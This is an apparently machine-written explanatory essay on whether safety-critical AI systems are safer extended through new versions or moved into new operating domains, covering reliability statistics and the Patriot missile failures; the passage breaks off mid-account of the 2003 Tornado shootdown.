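# Releasing new versions of a safety-critical AI system versus moving an existing system into a new operating domain

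## Two ways to extend a system already in use

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people. Engineers have long put brake controllers, infusion pumps and aircraft autopilots in this class, and it also includes artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose output steers a vehicle, sets a dose or picks a target. ISO 26262, the main international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to BSI's *road vehicles functional safety concept phase 1*, the British edition of one part of the standard, it does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it has broken. An AI system can fail dangerously in either way, since it may miss a child in a camera image even when the camera and computer work and the program runs exactly as written.

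Once a safety-critical AI system works, its makers and buyers usually want more from it. The makers can change the system and release a series of versions, testing each one. Or someone can leave the system as it is and use it where nobody has used it before.

Suppose a company trains a model on labelled photographs to detect pedestrians in images from a car's front camera, and the car brakes when the model detects a person in its path. A regulator approves the detector for dry daytime streets in one city. After two years without a serious miss, the company wants to extend the system. It could retrain the detector to find people standing partly behind parked cars and release the new version on the same streets, or it could let the existing detector run at night.

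### Versions, domains and re-evaluation

A version is a release whose software, model or hardware differs from that of the previous release. Retraining the model creates a new version even if the code stays the same, because training changes the numerical weights that determine the model's output.

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as places, weather, targets, users and length of use. For road vehicles the formal term is operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving, and defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. The limits can involve weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives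 the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, describes a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided road in dry conditions.

In its guidance on autonomous systems, the University of York asks developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions. For the invented detector, rain at noon is outside the domain.

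A list of permitted conditions leaves out how often each one occurs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats a domain as a probability distribution over situations, because the chance of failure depends on both which situations can occur and how often they do. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. Two cities may both have dry daytime streets with children on them, but if one has ten times as many children per mile, the same detector will probably miss more of them there.

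Domain transfer means using an existing system, with little or no change, in an operating domain for which nobody has evaluated it. Re-evaluation means testing and reviewing a system again after it or its operating domain has changed. When the system has changed, testers look especially for regressions, which are failures on something the earlier version did correctly. An average score can hide regressions. For example, a retrained detector that finds ten more cyclists but misses ten children the earlier version detected scores the same as before.

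### Four combinations

The system and its domain can each stay the same or change.

| System | Operating domain | The pedestrian detector | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Version 1 stays on dry daytime streets | Do the streets still resemble those of the original tests? |
| New version | Same | Version 2, with better detection behind parked cars, replaces version 1 | Has retraining caused regressions? |
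| Same | New | Version 1 runs at night | Does it find people in the dark? |
| New version | New | Version 2, with night images in its training, runs at night | Both of the above, and which change caused any failure |

In practice the rows overlap, because a system's domain can change even when the system does not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that drives the same roads in one city, with the same software, as the seasons change. In their worked example, adverse situations make up 14% of what the car meets in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer, so its task gets easier in spring and harder again in autumn. The invented detector would meet a similar change without leaving its approved domain, since dry winter days bring low sun and dark coats. Time in operation can matter too. In 1991 a US Patriot air-defence battery failed after running for longer than its designers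 had expected.

A new version can also carry an old function into new conditions. If the company retrains the detector on night images and then deploys it at night, its engineers will think of the result as an upgrade, but the cars will be in a domain where they have no record. Repeating the old daytime tests would reveal little about how they perform at night. Moving a system to a new domain also usually involves changing the system. A second city may need a new map, a different camera height or a lower threshold for braking, and after enough of these changes it is no longer accurate to call the system "nearly unchanged".

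This overlap affects which comparisons are fair. A company that wants night driving cannot get it from a new version that operates only in daylight. It must choose between a detector that it has changed and tested for night driving and one that it has neither changed nor tested for that use. Much of the appeal of releasing a new version comes from this comparison, but some of that appeal is due to the testing rather than the change.

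### The argument for versions

The argument that versions are the safer way rests on four premises:

1. Past evidence carries over better to a new version than to a new domain.
2. A release prompts re-evaluation, while moving an unchanged system may prompt none.
3. Each step from one version to the next is small enough for testers to find its faults.
4. Field experience with one version improves the next.

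Suppose that version 2 of the detector differs from version 1 only in how it handles people behind parked cars. The company has two years of records from the streets where version 2 will run, with the same mix of pedestrians, and most of those records are also evidence of how version 2 will perform. They are much weaker evidence of how version 1 will perform in the dark. Using old records to judge a new version is plausible for conventional software, because an engineer can point to the parts that nobody changed. The case is weaker for a retrained model, because one training run can alter every weight.

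Statistics alone do not favour releasing a new version over moving to a new domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat both a software update and a new city as changes of context that make the relevance of past evidence uncertain. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use the same formula for "City-B/Version-B", with one number for the assessor's confidence that the new combination is safer than the old. If the assessor is certain that it is, every fatality-free mile from the old combination counts towards the new one. Judging whether a new version deserves more of that confidence than a new city requires knowledge of what changed.

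The premise about re-evaluation concerns institutions more than software. A release has a date and a version number, and someone has to sign it off, so regulators can attach duties to it. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) calls for developers to revalidate software after any change, however small, to analyse the effect on the whole system and to run regression tests on unchanged parts that might be affected. NASA also calls for safety reviews of all software changes.

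An existing system can move into a new operating domain without a release to prompt a review. For example, a taxi firm might extend its hours, so that its detector starts working at night, without anyone revisiting the approval. FDA defines validation by reference to intended uses, so a new use should reopen the question, but someone has to notice that the use is new. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology raises a similar worry about government AI. He warns that one part of the Department of Homeland Security will pick up a model that another part built and reviewed for a different mission. He is concerned about privacy and civil rights rather than physical injury, but the new use would bypass review in much the same way. Rule-makers can close this gap. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*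 (2023) treats a substantial change to either the algorithms or the operating environment as grounds for fresh approval.

A release also doesn't guarantee a full test. The US National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), a study of weapons delivered in stages, concluded that comprehensive operational tests (trials under realistic conditions of use) are feasible only at major upgrades. Between those, the council expected the military to rely on component and subsystem tests, developmental tests, and the judgment of engineers and users. So the second premise holds in a weaker form: a release prompts some re-evaluation, and how much depends on how large the makers judge the change to be.

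That judgment is hard to make, even for small steps. Small steps do make problems easier to diagnose. If the company changed only one thing and version 2 misses someone whom version 1 would have found, it knows where to look. But FDA warns that a minor local change may alter the behaviour of the whole system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who drew up model safety arguments for Britain's defence science laboratory, also caution that the full impact of a change to a machine-learning component may be difficult to determine. They suggest a phased roll-out, with the new version going first to systems in a limited role. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related statistical method, "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of failure-free operation over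 the next stretch. This limits the risk early on, when there is little evidence, and the estimates tighten as safe operation accumulates.

However, the company can also deploy an existing version in stages. It could first use the old detector at dusk on three quiet streets, with a human driver ready to brake, and widen its use from there. Staged deployment is a reason to prefer releasing new versions only to the extent that people who move an existing system into a new domain tend to do it all at once.

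The National Research Council expected earlier versions in service to supply very useful data on a system's strengths and weaknesses before the next stage of development. For example, if someone logs the detector's near misses at an awkward crossing, developers can use the log as training material and as a test that every later version must pass. A domain transfer also produces field experience, perhaps more instructive because the failures are new, but pedestrians out at night are exposed to the risk of those failures while the company learns. The company can do little with what it learns except withdraw the detector, restrict it or change it, and changing it means releasing a new version.

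### The argument for a mature system

The same field experience can also be a reason to keep the existing version. Software does not wear out, and FDA observes that it may even improve with age as people find and remove latent defects, though new defects from later changes sometimes offset the improvement. After a detector has run for two years without problems, its users know how it behaves, and some of that knowledge no longer applies each time it is retrained.

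FDA's recall data support this argument. The agency analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. Of those 242, 192 (79%) were caused by defects introduced when the software was changed after its initial production and distribution. FDA says changes go wrong easily because even short programs can be too complex to understand fully, and the engineers who maintain a program may not have helped write it. Because code is easy to change, managers also mistakenly think that software needs less control than hardware, while FDA believes it needs more.

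The case is stronger still if the detector generalises. If it has learned what people look like anywhere, and not merely on these streets at noon, it doesn't need separate development for each place. The ideal is the level 5 vehicle, at the top of SAE's scale of automation, whose operating domain the ISO standard *Road Vehicles* describes as unlimited. Using a single system everywhere would have safety advantages, because every mile driven would add to one record and operators could learn from failures in other cities. Local versions would split that record. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that an operator running several versions at once, even in a single fleet, has to make sure they interact safely.

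Reuse also has support because it is cheaper and faster. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 makes "Default to Enterprise Reuse" a basic tenet of the department's software work, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The policy's stated aims are efficiency and quicker delivery, so it is not evidence that reuse is safer.

FDA's 79% figure supports a warning against releasing changes without thorough re-evaluation, but it doesn't give a rate of failure per change, because there is no count of the changes that caused no trouble. It also doesn't compare changed software with unchanged software in new uses, which is the comparison at issue here, and the recalls date from the 1990s, long before learned models were common in medical devices. Keeping the old version also carries risk. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to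 weigh the risk of updating against the risk of not updating, which may be greater if someone has found a critical flaw or if the operating environment has changed.

The harder problem for the argument is that a system's maturity depends on the conditions in which it has been used. FDA notes that software branches, running different code for different inputs, so a defect can stay hidden until long after release, when some input reaches it. Two years on dry daytime streets expose faults in the code that those conditions exercise, but rain, darkness or another city may trigger other code. A learned model lacks such distinct branches, but similar reasoning applies to kinds of image it has rarely or never processed. A mature system's record is therefore most persuasive where the new domain produces much the same situations as the old one, about as often. Where the domains differ more, the argument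 relies on generalisation, and the company can find out how well its detector generalises to the night only by testing it at night.

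## How far a past safety record carries over

Statistics can quantify the first premise, that past evidence carries over better to a new version than to a new domain. Suppose the pedestrian detector runs in 200 cars, each driving 7,500 daytime hours over the two years, and never seriously misses anyone. The company then has 1.5 million failure-free hours. It needs to know how low a failure rate those hours support, and how much of that support remains after it retrains the detector or moves it to a new domain.

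### The 3/n rule

Let λ be the detector's failure rate, in serious misses per hour. If the rate is constant and each hour is independent of the others, the probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very close to e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a run, look for the rate that would produce it only 5% of the time:

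e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3/n

Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free hours gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For the detector, 3 divided by 1.5 million gives 2 failures per million hours. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for miles and for demands, the occasions when a safety system has to act. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show that they match human drivers. The figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* show that this is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

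The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing so clean a record. This is different from a 95% probability that this detector is better than the bound. Calculating that kind of probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in.

The rule also assumes that the system and its operational profile stay the same during the n hours and afterwards. A new version violates this assumption by changing the system, and a new domain does so by changing the operational profile. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, add that the hardware must stay the same and that someone must reliably record faults. In their view, the count restarts after any failure, and after any change unless engineers can justify keeping the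 earlier data. They doubt that software often meets these conditions. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

### The limits of testing

Even when the assumptions hold, a clean record supports only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the best-known target in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion clean hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 34 years for 10,000 units. Adding up hours across units also has a weakness. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a million copies of a program that each run for an hour. Together they run for a million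 hours, but this doesn't show whether any copy would run for a second hour without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result using Bayesian inference. An assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t₀ failure-free hours should put the probability of a further t failure-free hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, so the assessor must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

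Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers find and remove frequent faults early, which leaves faults that each appear very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

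Assessors who want more confidence in a system's reliability than testing can give them must start with a strong prior belief that it is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe from the start that the system meets that requirement. The obvious source for such a belief is the record of an earlier system, or of the same system used elsewhere.

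### The same system among different situations

When an existing system moves, its overall failure rate is a sum over the kinds of situation it meets. If situation i takes up a share sᵢ of operating time and the system fails in it at rate λᵢ, then

λ = s₁λ₁ + s₂λ₂ + s₃λ₃ + …

Suppose that the detector fails once per million hours in ordinary situations and once per thousand hours in a rare one, when someone steps out from behind a parked van. On its present streets the rare situation takes up 0.1% of driving time. In a market district across town it takes up 10%. In failures per million hours:

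- present streets: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 2
- market district: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ 101

The failure rate rises about fiftyfold even though the detector is unchanged. A rate of 2 per million is the highest the 3/n rule allows after 1.5 million failure-free hours, so the company could have a record with no failures and still see this increase.

The old hours keep some value. How much depends on the situation whose share grows most, here by a factor of 100. In the worst case, the detector fails only in that situation, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises by the same factor, from 2 to 200 per million hours. The 1.5 million old hours are then equivalent to 15,000 hours in the market district. If the new domain contains a situation that never occurred in the old one, the factor is infinite and the old record gives no upper bound. Such a situation can also arise without a move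 to a new domain, as the leap day did in Daniels and Tudor's example after four years with a share of zero.

This calculation works only if the company knows the share of each situation in both places and the failure rate in each situation stays the same after the move. Neither condition is easy to establish. In *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (1997), a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen concluded that differences in operational profile restrict the use of general operating experience to estimate the reliability of a particular plant's software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers did not know how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software, and so could not convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another.

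Better logs would make a past safety record more useful in a new domain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a safety monitor in a self-driving car that logs every decision with the software version, the inputs and a tag for the driving conditions. With these tags, a company could estimate the failure rate in each set of conditions and reweight the rates by how common those conditions are in a new city. A bare count of failures is much less useful. The paper's calculations show that if the log doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious use of it can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

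### Credit for equipment that is "proven in use"

Safety standards carry a record over more simply. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels and sets development methods for each. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a plant operator who prefers a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed against the standard may use it only if it is "proven in use". exida's *Proven in use* lists the evidence required: enough operating hours, a revision history, a fault-reporting system and data on failures in the field, so that assessors can look for signs of design faults.

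An annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives the failure-free history that software in continuous operation needs. At 95% confidence, this is 3 million hours for the lowest integrity level and 3 billion for the highest. These figures come from the 3/n rule, so they depend on its assumptions. The standard therefore also requires the earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them, as Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* explains. If they differ at all, the claim also needs analysis and testing.

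How far a safety record carries over depends largely on how similar the new use must be to the old one. An essay from RVS, a German computing group, describes a hypothetical case in which control software with half a million failure-free hours is moved, unchanged, onto equipment with new peripheral chips and drivers. Its owner has convinced an assessor, to a very high standard, that the new drivers behave exactly like the old ones. The essay criticises the software part of IEC 61508 for requiring less than this, only "sufficiently similar" use. Half a million hours is also well short of the 3 million in the annex.

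Civil aviation is stricter. Under its software standard, DO-178C, engineers cannot use software failure rates in a safety assessment as they would hardware failure rates, although Daniels and Tudor report strong industry lobbying to accept software on its service history. Both positions accept or reject a record as a whole. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise this because reusing a whole record can lead to overconfidence, while discarding it wastes evidence that was expensive to collect.

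### A replacement "thought to be better"

A new version in the same domain leaves the shares unchanged but may change any of the failure rates. Engineers usually release it because they think it is better, and assessors need a way to decide how much to rely on that opinion. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for a system that replaces an older one doing the same job in the same environment. Its example is the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. It measures reliability as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when the reactor needs it.

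Call this probability a for the old system and b for the new one. Neither is known. An ordinary Bayesian assessor would have to write down a complete probability distribution over every possible pair of values, which almost nobody could justify. Littlewood and colleagues ask for two statements instead:

- The old system is at least as good as some figure p, except for a doubt d. In symbols, P(a ≤ p) = 1 − d.
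- The new system is no worse than the old one, with confidence c. In symbols, P(b ≤ a) = c.

The old system's record is the evidence for the first statement. A long clean history might support "I am 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand", which makes p = 0.001 and d = 0.01. The second statement comes from comparing the two designs.

Many distributions fit both statements. The method searches all of them for the one that makes the new system look worst, and reports the result. This is why its inventors call it conservative Bayesian inference. Before anyone tests the new system, the reasoning is short. The doubt about the first statement is d and the doubt about the second is 1 − c, so both statements are true with a probability of at least c − d. If both are true, the new system fails on at most a fraction p of demands. Otherwise a pessimist assumes that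 it fails every time. When c is greater than d, the expected value of b is therefore at most

1 − (c − d)(1 − p)

When c is no greater than d, the bound is 1, and the old record counts for nothing.

Then the new system passes n realistic tests without failing. A system that always failed would not have got through them, so the pessimist has to find a less extreme worst case. The remaining probability now goes to a single value z, bad enough to matter but good enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing. With w = c − d, the main theorem gives this upper bound on the expected value of b:

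[(1 − w) z (1 − z)ⁿ + w p (1 − p)ⁿ] / [(1 − w)(1 − z)ⁿ + w (1 − p)ⁿ]

where z is the value above p that makes the expression largest. In words, the bound is a weighted average of a bad failure probability z and the old system's figure p, and each clean test moves weight from z towards p.

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, the formulas give these bounds on the new system's expected probability of failure:

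| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Before testing, a 10% doubt about the improvement makes the bound ten times worse. A thousand failure-free tests almost remove the difference. The bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has claimed no better than 0.001 for the old system and only that the new one is no worse. A lower bound requires a stronger belief about the old system. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests and 90% confidence in the new system bring the bound down to 0.000037.

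If the assessor doubts the replacement, using the old record can also require more testing than ignoring it. In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor has a complete distribution for the old system. With 90% confidence in the replacement, it takes 100,000 clean tests to support a figure of 0.000114, whereas a classical calculation that ignores the old system needs about 40,000 at 99% confidence. With full confidence in the replacement, 100,000 clean tests support a figure for which the classical method would need about 175,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods support different kinds of claim, but it shows how sensitive the benefit of the old record is to c, the confidence in the replacement.

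According to the paper, using the old system's distribution as the prior belief for the new one is also optimistic rather than cautious, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. That distribution leaves out the possibility that the old system was poor and the new one is slightly better, just good enough to pass the tests but still unsafe.

The weak point of the method is the confidence c. Littlewood and colleagues say that they chose their numbers arbitrarily and know of no case in which anyone has expressed this confidence as a figure. They suggest that a bug fix supports a value above 0.5, because programmers who fix a bug succeed more often than they make things worse, and that adding a monitor that catches some of the old failures supports a much higher value. But a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system worse if the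 specification misdescribes what the system needs. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to build a record, could in principle lead to very high reliability, but only if the parts interact in simple ways that engineers understand. For some large programs, the next fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good.

### Self-driving cars

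The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its environment changes. The second statement then becomes "the new environment is no worse than the old one". Littlewood and colleagues note this and cite the reuse of Ariane 4's inertial platform in Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many fatality-free miles a self-driving car needs in a new city, or after a change of version, when the assessor doubts that it is as safe as before. The goal is 95% confidence that the car meets the human fatality rate. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the original car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, that car needs 69 million fatality-free miles. After that, the new city or version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the original, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170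 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The last figure is more than twice what the original car needed because the assessor has a direct belief about the original's safety but only a belief about how the new case compares with it.

More miles from the original version or city help only up to a point. Beyond that, an exceptionally clean record suggests that the original was exceptionally safe, which makes it harder to believe that the new version or city is no worse, so the number of new miles required starts to rise again.

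In the seasonal example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter can substitute 1,000 clean winter scenarios for about 120 summer ones. If the system already has 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence in the safety target from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. The same credit would apply to a move from day to night only if the assessor had grounds to believe that night driving was no harder for the detector than day driving.

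As evidence that a new version is safe, companies sometimes cite a trend, such as human drivers having to take over less often. Zhao and colleagues argue that such a trend cannot support a safety claim, because some updates can make the car worse even while the overall trend improves, and the latest update may be one of them. Bloomfield and colleagues go further in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). They want some road testing of every software version. For machine-learning components, they think it is probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim, since nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has carried over.

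### Which change keeps more of the record

A driving system's overall failure rate is the sum, across all types of situation, of each type's share of driving multiplied by the system's failure rate in it. How much of a past safety record carries over depends on which of these a change affects. Releasing a new version on the same streets may change the failure rates but leaves the mix of situations as it was. When an existing version moves to a new district, the mix changes, and the old failure rates still apply only if the situations really are alike.

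Suppose engineers can show that version 2 of the detector differs from version 1 only when someone steps out from behind a van. On the present streets that situation makes up 0.1% of driving, so 1,500 failure-free hours of staged tests are enough to support a limit of 2 failures per million hours of driving from that situation. In the market district, where the situation makes up 10% of driving, the existing version would need 150,000 failure-free hours to support the same limit. A contained change to conventional software therefore preserves far more of the record than a move into a district with many more hard situations.

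Retraining can reverse the result if nobody can say which failure rates have changed in version 2. The company then needs fresh evidence for ordinary situations as well, which means another 1.5 million hours by the 3/n rule. The existing version in the market district keeps its record for ordinary situations and needs new evidence only for the vans. If the new district had about the same share of vans as the old streets, and no unfamiliar situations, nearly the whole record would carry over.

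The retrained version has an advantage because the company can replay two years of recorded images from the streets where it will run and compare its outputs with those of version 1. Zhao and colleagues list regression tests and simulation before release among the ways to build confidence that a version is no worse than the last. The recorded images make a realistic test, even though the outcomes from those two years no longer count directly as evidence of the new version's safety. No such recordings exist for a domain in which the detector has never run.

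## Military systems used in conditions they were not built for

Armed forces often use weapons in conditions the designers did not expect, partly because the enemy chooses many of those conditions. This happened to the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in two wars. Investigators have published enough about both cases to test the second premise, that releasing a new version prompts re-evaluation but moving an unchanged system into a new domain may not.

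A Patriot battery has a ground radar, a control station and eight missile launchers. Its computer classifies the objects the radar detects, predicts their paths and directs interceptor missiles at them, while a small crew supervises. Programmers wrote the original software in assembly language, so investigators could trace a failure to particular instructions, which is rarely possible with a learned model.

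### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran.

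Patriot's designers planned for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They expected a battery to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army put its batteries in more or less permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph. When the Scud reached Dhahran, the battery had been running continuously for over 100 hours.

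Running time mattered because of how the software tracked targets. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted its next position from its speed and the time of detection. It then processed signals only from that part of the sky, called the "range gate". If an object appeared there, the software treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the software would lose a missile that the radar could detect.

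The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that cutting off the remaining digits made every time too short by a fraction 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million:

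timing error = running time × 2⁻²⁰

One hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, which gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO lists the error and the resulting shift in the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
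| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 mph that GAO gives elsewhere. At 3,750 mph, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, after about 20 hours.

The range gate's shift depends on both the target's speed and the system's running time, and both had changed. After four hours, with an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph, the same fault would have shifted the gate by only about 9 metres. In the conditions the designers expected, the fault could have gone unnoticed for years.

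### A fault from a new version

Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that this explanation was incomplete. The software tracks a missile using the time between two radar detections, so how long the computer has been running should not matter. If both clock readings are too low by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For detections a second apart, that error would misplace a Scud by about 2 millimetres.

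According to Skeel, the errors had stopped cancelling because of a wartime change to the software. To help adapt Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the prediction included the whole error that had built up since the computer started.

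If Skeel is right, Dhahran was a regression as well as a domain transfer, because the new version introduced the fault that the long running time made fatal. He does not name the people who told him about the subroutine, and GAO does not mention it, but his account explains why an error in the clock affected the tracking at all. The old version might still have missed the Scud. The programmers were changing the software because its designers had never meant it for such fast targets, and Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds even with a correct clock.

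### Two weeks' warning

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. US commanders had decided not to attach recorders to theirs because they thought the devices might cause a shutdown.

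The office corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. On 21 February it sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message did not say how long a run would cause the problem, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software had to travel by air and road through a war zone, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

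Nobody had used the Israeli data to work out when the system would fail, although the calculation is short. If 8 hours produce a 20% shift, 20 hours produce 50%. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart every few hours would have protected the barracks from this fault without new software.

GAO's chronology supports the fourth premise, that field experience improves the next version. The Army had a corrected release five days after the Israeli data arrived. But a new version helps users only once they have it, and until then they need a safe limit on how they use the old one.

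The Patriot case supports the second premise less well. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, so there were releases that could have prompted a review. But GAO mentions an endurance test, meant to check for other problems with long running times, only in its account of what the Army did after the war. A review prompted by a release naturally concentrates on what the programmers meant to change. They had not chosen to change the running time, which changed because crews left the Patriot batteries switched on.

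### Iraq, 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Patriot had been upgraded many times. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 improving its ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot crews in the war engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

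Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The battery's crew had reportedly left it running automatically while they took cover, and the system had wrongly identified the pilot's aircraft as hostile.

The nine missiles arrived during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 per missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for these conditions.

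A rough calculation shows how the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles affects the share of Patriot engagements that are against friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. At that rate, in a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, Patriot would on average shoot down 0.05 friendly aircraft while its crews engaged 1,000 missiles. In Iraq, it shot down two while its crews engaged nine missiles, so 18% of all engagements were against friendly aircraft. The true error rate per encounter is unknown, since many sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. But the arithmetic is the same as for the pedestrian detector in the market district, where only the mix of situations changed.

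### The Tornado

On 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. They sent an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply, and fired in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the Army should have used much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

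Other things went wrong at the same time:

- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they lacked a full picture of the airspace.
- They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simple form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not reveal.
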